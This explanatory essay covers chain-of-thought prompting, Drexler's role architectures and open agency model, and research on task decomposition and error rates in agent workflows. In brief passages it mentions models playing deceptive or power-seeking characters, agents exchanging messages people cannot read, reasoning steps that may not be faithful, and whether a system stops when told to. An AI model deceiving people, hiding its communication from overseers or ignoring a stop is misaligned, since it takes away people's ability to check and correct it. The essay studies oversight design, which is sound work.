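# Chain-of-thought prompting and whether AI models can plan their own workflows

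## What would it mean for a model to plan its own workflow?

Chain-of-thought prompting is a way to get better answers from an AI language model by having it write intermediate steps before its answer. Workflow planning applies a similar idea to bigger jobs, with the model writing down how to divide a job, in what order to do the parts, and which program or person should do each one. Eric Drexler, whom Clark (2026) calls "one of the godfathers of nanotechnology" in *Import AI 441*, connected the two in March 2023. He hoped that models could propose the structure of a large task, and he wanted that structure to be visible partly so that people could understand the work.

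Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan two nights in Lisbon for four people, one of whom uses a wheelchair, for no more than €1,500. The text they type is the prompt, and the program that answers is a language model. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how such a model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions.

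The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters. Developers pay by the token. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for one of the strongest current models, lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, reading 200,000 tokens of hotel and airline pages would cost $1.60, and writing a 5,000-token itinerary would cost 20 cents.

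A model can only consider at one time what fits in its context window, a kind of working memory. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has a window of a million tokens. But an engineer at Anthropic reports that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as their context windows fill up.

On its own, a language model only produces text. It needs tools, such as a flight search, to find real fares. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, where it calls a tool, reads the result and then makes its next call.

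One agent could do the whole job, but the traveller might prefer to split it among several. One could look for flights, another could look for hotels with step-free rooms, a third could check the combination against the budget, and a fourth could make the bookings. Each agent would have a role, which is a bounded part of the task with its own instructions and sometimes its own context window, tools and permissions. For example, the agent that searches for hotels doesn't need the traveller's credit card number.

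A workflow consists of the subtasks, their order, which agent does each one, and what information passes between them. It is easy to overlook the information. If the note about the wheelchair reaches the hotel agent but not the flight agent, the trip can go wrong even if the flight agent finds an excellent fare.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "workflow" more narrowly than Drexler does. It keeps the word for systems in which code written in advance fixes the path, and uses "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. Drexler's usage covers any arrangement of a task, whoever designed it. In that wider sense, a model plans its own workflow when the model, and not a programmer, decides what the subtasks are. Anthropic describes one common design of this kind, in which a central model, the orchestrator, splits up the task, hands the pieces to other models and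 combines their results. The company recommends it when nobody can predict the subtasks, as when a change to a program may touch an unknown number of files.

So a model that gets only the Lisbon request has to infer that the wheelchair matters to both searches, that the two searches share a budget, and that payment should wait until the traveller has agreed.

### Drexler's case for roles

Drexler's essay *Role Architectures* (30 March 2023) argues that language models do not fit the usual picture of advanced AI. For decades, researchers had imagined a single agent that has lasting goals, learns from its own actions and may seek power. Language models learn by predicting text, and by default they have no goals of their own and no memory beyond the context window. Drexler still saw risks, because the models can play almost any character that appears in their training text, including deceptive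 and power-seeking ones. He also noted that developers could easily add long-term memory. Part of his description is now out of date, since the agents that the Anthropic engineer describes work for hours and pass notes to one another in files.

He proposes that we stop requiring a model to behave well in all circumstances. A public chatbot has to cope with whatever anyone types, but a model in a narrow role, with known inputs and a limited set of actions, has to behave acceptably only in that role, which is a much weaker requirement. He adds that no single proposal, judgement or action should carry high stakes, and that plans should proceed in small steps that people can review and revise. Under these conditions, he thinks, models that usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes could still do important work.

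Even if one model can do the whole job, Drexler suggests having it help design the roles and then fill all of them, to gain transparency and safety as well. The flight searcher and the budget checker can be the same model with different prompts, so he expects an extra role to cost very little. Where a role needs special training, developers can spread the cost over many copies of the model, which employers cannot do with staff.

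"Very little" looks like an optimistic estimate of the cost. When an engineer at Anthropic asked for a program for making retro video games, a team of three agents cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but only the team produced a game that worked.

In a four-sentence passage, Drexler gives two reasons for dividing tasks into roles. First, problems have their own structure. A trip involves transport, lodging and payment however one books it. Second, people want "legible solutions", which they can read well enough to find the mistakes. If models can propose the structure themselves, he writes, "so much the better", and he points to chain-of-thought prompting as an example. He adds in a footnote that asking a system to decompose a task into roles closely parallels that technique. He offers no experiments to support these claims. He ends by remarking that "Planning a workflow is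 an aspect of the workflow itself", which means that planning is another role people can assign, check and limit like the rest.

### Whether the bitter lesson applies

An obvious objection to dividing a workflow into fixed roles, such as planner, critic and booker, is that it looks a lot like a mistake AI researchers have made before. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build in their own understanding of the problem, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a general method that uses far more computation overtakes them. For example, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game.

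Drexler replies that the lesson concerns how developers build and train models, not how people apply them afterwards. Simple, general training produces a model that can fill many specialised roles, but he points out that this does not mean one prompt will suit them all.

Developers' experience since then supports him only in part. Martin (2025) describes a web research tool that he released in late 2024. A model split each request into report sections, and worker models then researched and wrote the sections in parallel. He had kept the models from calling tools because they did so unreliably at the time. Within months they had improved at it, but his design could not use that ability. The fixed split into sections also suited some requests badly, and the reports were sometimes disjointed because the workers wrote in parallel. Martin then let the system plan its research flexibly but still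 had each agent write its own section, and the reports stayed disjointed until he moved all the writing into one final step.

The engineer at Anthropic had a similar experience with whole applications. In the team of agents, a planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the code and an evaluator tried out the result. With Claude Opus 4.5, the generator worked through one feature at a time. The engineer removed that division with the next model, Opus 4.6, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without it. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started building at once and produced an application with fewer features. The engineer also kept the evaluator, though it was worth using only on work near the limit of what the model could do reliably alone. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues more generally that the software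 around a model encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that those assumptions become outdated.

These are builders' accounts of their own systems, so we can't use them to estimate how often roles remain after they stop being useful. But they suggest that Drexler's distinction is too sharp. Structure in an application can limit a model, much as hand-designed features once limited computer vision.

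In both cases, though, the structure that became outdated was one a person had designed around a particular model's weaknesses. Drexler could have made a better reply by pointing this out. Sutton advised researchers to build in methods that can discover structure, rather than the structures people have already discovered. A model that decides how to divide up each new task is closer to that advice than a fixed set of roles.

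Drexler's other reason for wanting roles is that people can read how the work is divided, and this raises a problem too. If a stronger model would do the job faster or better without the division, keeping it means giving up some speed or quality, and someone has to decide whether legibility is worth that.

### The open agency model

The safety side of the argument comes from Drexler's February 2023 post *The Open Agency Model*, which contrasts two ways of organising powerful AI. In the first, a single agent holds the goals, makes the plans and carries them out, and people may not be able to see what it is planning. In the second, which he calls an open agency, these functions belong to different roles.

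For the Lisbon trip, this would roughly mean giving several models the goal as a prompt and having them propose different plans. Other models would criticise and compare the plans, which might reveal that the cheapest hotel has steps at the entrance. The traveller would then choose a plan. Agents with a fixed task, budget and deadline would carry it out step by step, while separate monitoring would show whether it needed revision. Drexler gives travel planning as an everyday example, in which making the reservations is the bounded task.

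He has larger undertakings in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, which require combining many skills over time. He accepts that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for driving a car or playing a board game. The roles are separate, but the same very capable model could in principle fill any or all of them.

Safety is supposed to come more from the arrangement than from the goodness of any one model. Most proposals go unused, so a bad one does damage only if both the critics and the person choosing fail to reject it. The agents that carry out a plan need a description they can follow, and people may be able to read it too. Drexler would treat a badly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection, but he accepts that, while developing proposals, models may exchange messages people cannot read. Readers of the post doubted that open agencies would be fast or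 cheap enough, or that a system built from well-behaved parts would itself behave well.

The idea predates current chatbots. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described general intelligence as an expanding set of AI services, one of which is the development of new services. His recent restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, keeps the outline, in which competing models plan, people choose with advice from AI, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks, and assessment leads to revision. Drexler also writes there that AI has moved towards his view, since systems with many components now dominate and orchestration has become central. That claim is about how developers build AI systems, and it leaves open whether anyone can follow what the systems are doing.

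### Three claims in one passage

When Drexler wrote that models might propose the structures themselves, he joined three claims that need separate evidence.

The most modest claim is that models can supply useful structure, since chain-of-thought prompting already has them do so on a small scale. Experiments on written steps are directly relevant to this claim, but extending their results to workflows relies on an imperfect analogy. A model that works through an arithmetic problem keeps all its steps in one context window, where each can inform the next. A workflow may spread the work over several windows, and whoever designs it also has to decide what to tell each agent, which agents may spend money, and what happens when one fails.

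Competence is the stronger claim that models reliably propose good structures, including on unfamiliar tasks. One sensible plan for Lisbon would not establish this. The evidence has to come from many tasks and compare the model's plans with plans that people wrote, and with a single model that gets the same amount of computation but no plan. It also matters how much of the workflow the model designed. In the Anthropic example, the model wrote the specification, but a person had chosen the three roles. That person had also told the planner to be ambitious and to leave out detailed technical instructions, for fear that an early mistake would spread through the whole build.

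The remaining claim is that people can understand the result more easily, and can direct, limit, stop and correct it. Task scores don't measure this. To test it, one could give people a workflow with a step missing and see whether they notice, or tell a running system to stop and see whether it does. Reading the written plan will not help much unless it matches what the agents do.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A model could write a plan that is easy to understand but puts a wheelchair user in a hotel with steps at the entrance. It could write an excellent plan that uses so many agents and messages that nobody can check it. Or the traveller could notice the steps when reading the plan, but only after the booking agent has paid for the hotel.

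## How does chain-of-thought prompting work, and when does it help?

Most of the early evidence that models can supply useful structure comes from arithmetic word problems. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) named the technique and illustrated it with a problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that had to answer immediately wrote 27. When a prompt led it to write out the steps first, the model calculated that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

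The difference comes from how a language model produces text. The model reads everything in its context window, does a fixed amount of calculation and gives a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so what the model has written becomes part of what it reads next. The table shows this for the apples, with several tokens grouped into each row.

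| Text the model reads | Text it adds |
|---|---|
| The problem | 23 − 20 = 3 |
| The problem, 23 − 20 = 3 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| The problem, 23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9 | The answer is 9 |

To answer immediately, the model has to do both the subtraction and the addition while computing one or two tokens. If it writes out the steps, the result of the subtraction, 3, is already in the text when it gets to the addition. The model would also reuse a wrong result, so if it had written 23 − 20 = 13, it would probably have gone on to answer 19.

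### From scratchpads to worked examples

Researchers were training models to write out steps before the technique had this name. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) called the space for these steps a scratchpad. One of their training examples added 29 and 57 by the school method: 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, so the answer is 86. They trained models on numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models trained only on sums and answers failed completely on the longer numbers. Models trained with a scratchpad could add some of them correctly, and larger models did better.

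The scratchpad didn't help at first with real Python programs. After training on only 374 programming tasks, a model correctly predicted the programs' output for 5% of the test tasks with a scratchpad and 10% without one. More training data later improved the scratchpad results. In another experiment, the team gave a model no extra training but put four worked polynomial problems in its prompt, and accuracy rose from 8.8% to 20.1%.

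Wei and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting by writing eight word problems with step-by-step solutions and placing them in the prompt before the new problem. They tried this with several models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The largest model was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It solved 17.9% of the problems when the examples in the prompt gave only questions and answers, and 56.9% when they included the steps. The previous best was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that was specially trained on such problems and used a second model to check its answers.

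The benefit depended heavily on model size. The appendix to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* gives scores for two smaller versions of PaLM. Writing out steps raised accuracy from 9.6% to 29.9% in the version with 62 billion parameters, but lowered it slightly, from 4.9% to 4.1%, in the version with 8 billion. The small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. The size a model needs has been falling since, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to better methods and to training on chains of thought.

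The team also read 50 chains that ended in a correct answer and 50 that ended in a wrong one. Only one or two of the correct answers were lucky. Of the chains that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were right except for a small error, such as a miscalculation or a missing step, and the rest reflected a misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent. So a reader could often find the mistake, at least in problems that a schoolchild could check.

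### What the ablations rule out

An ablation changes or removes one part of a method to test whether that part matters. Wei and colleagues ran three, using PaLM and an older Google model called LaMDA. The table gives LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K and on a toy task in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" becomes "yn".

| What the examples in the prompt contain | GSM8K | Last letters |
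|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 77.5% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | Not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 0.0% |

On GSM8K, having the model write only an equation before answering did not help, which suggests that the steps don't help only because they contain the right equation. In one problem, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. When the model wrote only an equation, it wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. When it wrote out the steps in words, it found that the player scored 5 points in the second period and 9 in total. Writing only the equation did help on easier problems, where the equation is close to the wording.

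Another possible explanation was that any extra tokens would help, since the model does more calculation in total. To test this, the team had the model write a row of dots as long as the equation before its answer. The model did no better than when it answered at once. This rules out length alone as the explanation for the gains from prompting, but a model with special training might still learn to make use of dots.

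The gain disappeared when the steps came after the answer, which suggests that they do more than remind the model of relevant knowledge. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where further steps led a small Llama model away from the correct answer. Asked how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks, the model began with "16 liters", worked out the correct figure of 15 a few lines later, and then kept inventing steps until it returned to 16.

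### One sentence in place of examples

In the experiments with worked examples, a person showed the model what a good set of steps looks like. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the examples and added only the sentence "Let's think step by step." After the model wrote its steps, they fed the whole text back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. Researchers call prompting without examples zero-shot prompting.

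With a version of GPT-3, the sentence raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. On MultiArith, a set of easier multi-step problems, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Eight worked examples raised it further, to 48.7% on GSM8K and 93.0% on MultiArith.

Kojima and colleagues compared 16 openings on MultiArith. "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" scored 72.2%, while "Let's think" scored 57.5%. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly less than using no opening. The single word "First," scored 77.3%. That opening came from earlier work in which a model lists the actions a robot should take.

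This supports Drexler's hint better than the worked examples do, because the model determines the steps itself. Other researchers later prompted models to list subproblems before solving any of them.

Wei and colleagues also tested something closer to planning. They gave PaLM instructions for a robot, such as bringing the user a snack that isn't a fruit. The model wrote a short explanation (an energy bar is not a fruit) and then a plan to find the bar, pick it up, find the user and put it down. Writing the explanation first raised the share of correct plans from 80.8% to 91.7%. But the test had only 120 instructions, and the robot had a fixed set of actions, so the model did not have to decide who should do each task or what to pass on.

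### Why writing adds computing power

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. A layer can do many calculations side by side, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers, or depth, is fixed, which limits how many dependent calculations a transformer can do in a row before it writes a token, however wide its layers are.

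A natural way to work out where each of five cups ends up after repeated shuffling is to follow the shuffles one at a time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a mathematical version of this task. When the network had to give the final position at once, it was right about 20% of the time in most settings, about as often as guessing would be. When it wrote down the arrangement after every shuffle, it could solve the task well.

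Li and colleagues also tested whether the second network did better only because its training data contained all the intermediate arrangements. They trained a third network to predict those arrangements too, but without letting it read them back as input. It did much worse than the second network, which is good evidence that the benefit comes from reusing written results.

They also proved a general result about Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. If a circuit with T gates can solve a problem, some transformer of fixed depth can solve it by writing roughly T tokens, each recording the output of one gate. To compute "B and not A", for example, the transformer writes the value of "not A", then uses that value and B to write the result. Computing each gate takes only a few layers, and once its value is in the text, the transformer can start on the next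 gate from the first layer. The proof also explains the result with the row of dots, because a dot doesn't record a result that a later step could use.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the benefit grows with the number of steps. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model may write before its answer. Leaving out logarithmic factors on the right, they showed that

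TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

Here TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps, and CoT(t(n)) is the set that a transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens. The left side means a transformer can match the Turing machine with about one token per step. The right side gives an upper limit on the problems a transformer can solve with t(n) tokens.

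If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of n, the gain is small at best. If it grows in proportion to n, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Most practical algorithms run in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarises later work with similar results, and adds that a transformer with unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine.

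Some of these results depend on widely believed but unproved conjectures about circuits, and the proofs use somewhat idealised transformers. A bigger gap between the theory and real models is that the theorems show a transformer with suitable parameters exists, but, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, training won't necessarily find it.

We can also learn very little from the theory about what the steps contain. In the circuit proof they are just ones and zeros, which would tell a reader almost nothing. Chains of thought are readable because models learn from human writing, and the mathematics doesn't require them to be. Li and colleagues note that even worked examples with incorrect steps can improve a model's answers.

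Some evidence suggests that models calculate as they write. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) reports an experiment with probes, which are small programs used to read a value from a model's internal activity. In multi-step arithmetic, the probes' predictions of each value improved a few tokens before the model wrote it. But arithmetic is an easy case, and we would need separate evidence that written steps are faithful on other tasks.

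### Where steps help little or do harm

If writing out steps mainly helps with long chains of dependent calculations, it should help less with questions that depend on knowledge or judgement. Sprague and colleagues tested this in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), combining results from over 100 papers with their own runs of 14 models on 20 datasets. They found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models were almost equally accurate with and without steps unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

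This matters for workflows because much of the work people delegate to agents looks more like research than algebra. HotpotQA, for example, is a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on it and found a median gain from chain-of-thought of 0.7 percentage points.

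Writing out steps can also make answers worse. With worked examples, GPT-3's score dropped from 79.5% to 73.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, and Kojima's single sentence also lowered its score. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it answered "house". The expected answer was the child's room. In arithmetic, the model sometimes found the right answer, then kept writing and changed it to a wrong one.

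Worked examples often transfer badly from one kind of problem to another. Kojima and colleagues gave GPT-3 examples from CommonsenseQA and tested it on MultiArith. It scored 27.0%, compared with 88.2% with arithmetic examples and 78.7% with the instruction alone and no examples. The main problem seems to be the mismatch in answer format, since the same examples lowered accuracy less on algebra questions that were multiple choice, like those in CommonsenseQA.

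Models did worse on longer problems even when the method stayed the same. After seeing worked examples of the last-letter task with two-word names, PaLM solved nearly all new two-word names but only 63% of four-word names. Current models would find such toy tasks easy, but examples that show a model how to plan a two-day trip still may not be enough for it to plan a two-week trip well.

Writing good examples was sometimes hard. Two of Wei's co-authors tried and failed to write steps that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, before a third wrote a version that worked perfectly.

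### The Wharton study

By 2025, "think step by step" was standard advice. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School tested whether it was still good advice. They asked each of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry 25 times with each of three prompts. One prompt told the model to think step by step, another told it to answer directly without explanation or thinking, and the third gave neither instruction.

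Five of the eight models were not reasoning models, which are specially trained to write a long chain of thought without being asked. Answering in steps rather than directly raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, could have been due to chance. Step-by-step requests took between 35% and 600% longer, or about 5 to 15 seconds.

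The average doesn't show that most models became less consistent. The researchers also counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 attempts. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro got 17.2% worse, and most of the others declined too. Reasoning in steps helped with hard questions but sometimes introduced errors on questions the models would otherwise have got right every time. In a workflow that repeats the same kind of subtask hundreds of times, those errors could outweigh the gains.

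Among the three reasoning models, chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini but lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and answers took 20% to 80% longer. Meincke and colleagues concluded that it was rarely worth the extra time for such models.

### How models came to write steps unasked

Reasoning models write steps without being instructed to because developers trained them to. One method, which goes back to the scratchpad, is to train the model to predict written-out solutions to problems, token by token. People don't need to write all of these solutions. A model can attempt each problem itself, and developers can keep the attempts that reach the right answer as new training examples.

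Reinforcement learning takes this further by having the model make many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems or code that has to pass tests. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. After many rounds, the model tends to write long chains in which it tries an approach, checks the result and starts again if something looks wrong, because such chains more often lead to correct answers. Merrill and Sabharwal had already suggested in 2023 that reinforcement learning might help models use the computing power that steps provide.

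If the reward depends only on the final answer, this kind of training favours steps that are useful to the model. People may also find these steps useful, but the training does not check for that.

Training has also changed the effect of worked examples. Pushkin and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each on GSM8K. Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, scored 83.8% when given only the problem and at most 74.2% when also given worked examples from the dataset. It easily beats PaLM's 2022 score at a small fraction of PaLM's size, but it does worse with worked examples, the method that produced PaLM's score.

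The researchers think the examples distract the model by making it copy an unfamiliar style and format. Consistent with this, nearly all of the loss disappeared when they took the examples from Mathstral's own correct solutions. Prompting still helped their general-purpose Llama model, which scored 67.3% with the problem alone and 81.4% with "Let's think step by step". The same sentence added only 2.3 points for Mathstral.

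This resembles what happened to Martin's research tool, whose fixed report sections became a handicap once models had improved.

### Whether the prompt still matters

A model may write out its reasoning even when the prompt asks only for the answer. The baseline then already includes much of the benefit of writing out steps, so the Wharton results don't show that steps have stopped mattering for good models. Ariel and colleagues looked at 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them, nothing had prevented the model from writing out its reasoning in the baseline.

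They therefore measured each model against two baselines. In the first, they asked for only the final answer. In the second, they wrote the start of the answer and let the model add at most 16 tokens, which left no room for working. The most accurate of their 36 models was Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, which they ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 competition maths problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy 2.7 points above the first baseline and 16.0 points above the second.

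The gap is large because the model usually showed its working even when asked not to. It went past 16 tokens on 79% of the problems, and every long maths answer in a sample the researchers checked contained some reasoning. Forcing a model to start its answer in a particular way can also disrupt it in other ways, so the missing steps may not account for all 16 points. Even so, the result suggests that telling this model to reason step by step is nearly redundant, but the steps themselves still help, at least in mathematics.

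The same distinction applies to the Wharton figures. Reasoning models still reason when told to answer directly, so the small gains for o3-mini and o4-mini measure only the effect of adding a chain-of-thought instruction, not the effect of reasoning itself.

Some older findings also look less secure. Ariel and colleagues checked the claim that larger models gain more from chain-of-thought prompting, using eight series of models, each in several sizes. On competition maths, the claim held for seven series when they compared against requested answers, but for only four when they compared against forced ones. On a set of logic and language tasks, however, it held for six series against requested answers and all eight against forced ones.

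Users of the newest models often can't choose whether the model reasons before it answers. Ariel and colleagues note that three leading developers now sell flagship models that reason by default, with no way to turn this off. If someone asks one of these models to plan a trip to Lisbon, it will write out some reasoning before it gives the plan, whether or not the prompt includes "Let's think step by step." The prompt can still affect what the model reasons about. For example, it can ask the model to identify which parts of the trip depend on one another before looking for hotels.

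## How does splitting a task into subtasks work, and when does it fail?

Chain-of-thought prompting often fails on problems that are longer than the examples in the prompt, as it did when PaLM was given four-word names. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues tried to fix this by having the model divide a problem into subproblems before solving any of them (*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2022).

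The method has two stages. In the first, the prompt shows a few problems that a person has divided into easier subproblems, and the model divides the new problem in the same way. In the second, software gives the model one subproblem at a time, starting with the easiest and ending with the original problem, and adds each answer to the prompt so the model can use it in the next step.

### The last-letter task by hand

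Suppose the task is to join the last letters of "hotel, ramp, ticket, beach". The model first divides the list into shorter lists, each one word longer than the one before. It then solves the task for each list in order.

| Subproblem | Earlier answer in the prompt | What the model works out |
|---|---|---|
| hotel, ramp | None | "l" and "p" make "lp" |
| hotel, ramp, ticket | "lp" | "lp" and "t" make "lpt" |
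| hotel, ramp, ticket, beach | "lpt" | "lpt" and "h" make "lpth" |

After the first row, each row adds the last letter of one new word to the previous answer, however long the list gets. So the prompt only has to show how to start and how to extend the answer when a word is added. Zhou and colleagues used two examples to show this. In the first, "think, machine" gives "ke". In the second, "think, machine, learning" starts from "ke" and adds "g". Their chain-of-thought prompt used the same two lists but worked out the longer one from scratch.

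They tested a version of GPT-3 on 500 lists of each length:

| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

The greater length of the least-to-most prompt doesn't explain the gap. Chain-of-thought prompting still reached only 38.4% on twelve-word lists when the prompt had eight examples instead of two.

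The best-known result came from SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands into actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. The hardest version requires longer action sequences than those in the training data. Least-to-most prompting solved 99.7% of the commands in this version, compared with 16.2% for chain-of-thought prompting. The least-to-most prompts contained 8 examples of how to divide a command and 14 of how to translate one, whereas earlier specialised systems had trained on more than 15,000 examples.

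These results are now mostly of historical interest, and Zhou and colleagues point out that both tasks are easy to divide. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the method raised accuracy only from 60.9% to 62.4%. Accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems that needed at least five steps but fell slightly on two-step problems.

### Who supplies the division

Least-to-most prompting relies on a person's examples of good divisions. Later methods changed how much the person has to provide.

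*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave each kind of subtask its own handler, which could be a model with a separate prompt or an ordinary program. One model writes the first subtask, software sends it to the right handler, and the model receives the answer before it writes the next subtask. To find out which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity came from, the system first searched for the manufacturer. It found Mack Rides, then searched for that company's country, which is Germany. The model could not write the second search in full until it had the company's name.

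A handler can also call itself. To reverse a long list, the system cuts it in half, reverses each half and joins them in the opposite order. If a half is still too long, the system splits it the same way, until each piece is short enough to reverse with a chain of thought. This let an older GPT-3 model reverse longer lists than it could with chain-of-thought prompting alone.

Khot and colleagues also tested whether one prompt with a detailed procedure could work as well as separate prompts. On a harder version of the last-letter task, a single chain of thought that spelled out the whole procedure did worse than separate handlers, which stayed close to 100% accuracy as the lists got longer. Some of the gains from splitting came simply from extracting answers more reliably. On GSM8K, adding a handler that only picked out the final answer from a finished chain of thought raised accuracy from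 36% to 50.6%, because the usual software missed answers in an unexpected format.

Ofir Press and colleagues proposed self-ask prompting in 2022, after finding that models could often answer both halves of a question but not the whole. Examples in the prompt lead the model to ask itself follow-up questions. If asked when the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born, it might first ask who wrote the book, answer John Boyne, and then ask when Boyne was born. Huang and Chang (2022), in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that self-ask divides and solves the question in a single pass, while the other splitting methods they survey use several.

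The weakness that prompted self-ask has shrunk but not disappeared. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, retested it on four kinds of two-step task, such as going from a book to its author's birth year. When GPT-4o got both steps right separately, it got the combined task wrong 49% of the time, compared with 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) also reports failure rates of up to 18% on two-step questions whose parts the model had answered correctly.

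In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) removed the examples. They replaced "Let's think step by step" with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", followed by an instruction to carry out the plan. The model writes the plan and the solution in a single response.

In a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-3 got 46 wrong with the older instruction. It left out a step in 12 of these, miscalculated in 7 and misunderstood the problem in 27. A plan might prevent missing steps, but a model that misunderstands a problem will probably plan a solution to the wrong problem. Across six sets of arithmetic problems, asking for a plan raised average accuracy from 70.4% to 72.9%. Fuller instructions, which also told the model to list the relevant quantities and calculate carefully, raised it to 76.7%, close to the 77.6% reached with worked examples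 written by people.

| Method | What people write | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most | Examples of divisions and solutions | All the subproblems, then their answers |
| Decomposed prompting | Example divisions and a handler for each kind of subtask | One subtask at a time, after seeing earlier answers |
| Self-ask | Examples with follow-up questions | Its own follow-up questions and answers |
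| Plan-and-solve | One general instruction | A plan, then the solution |

Plan-and-solve comes closest to Drexler's suggestion, because the model decides how to divide the whole task. But the plan alone added only 2.5 points, and the problems were easy to divide.

### How errors add up

Splitting a task makes each step easier, but it also creates more steps that can go wrong. If a workflow has ten steps, each succeeds 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

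0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The least-to-most results roughly follow this pattern. A success rate of 97.5% per word would give 90%, 82% and 74% on lists of 4, 8 and 12 words. The measured scores were 94%, 83% and 74%.

Checking each step helps a lot. Suppose a check catches 90% of errors, never rejects a correct step and allows one retry, which also succeeds 95% of the time. Each step then succeeds with probability

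0.95 + (0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.993

and all ten succeed about 93% of the time. Over a hundred steps, the check raises the chance of success from 0.6% to about 48%. False alarms cost something too. If the check also rejected 10% of correct steps, the ten-step figure would fall to about 89%, since some of the retries would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

In practice, errors are often not independent. A retry usually goes to the same model with the same prompt, so the model may make the same error again. If only half of the retries succeeded, the ten-step workflow would succeed about 76% of the time instead of 93%. A model that checks its own work may also repeat the misreading that caused the error, in which case it will catch fewer than 90% of its mistakes.

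A workflow can be more likely to succeed when its errors occur together. In the extreme case, the only error is a misreading that happens 5% of the time and spoils all ten steps, so the workflow succeeds 95% of the time. But the usual remedies, such as retrying or taking a vote, would do little for the remaining 5%.

### A million steps without an error

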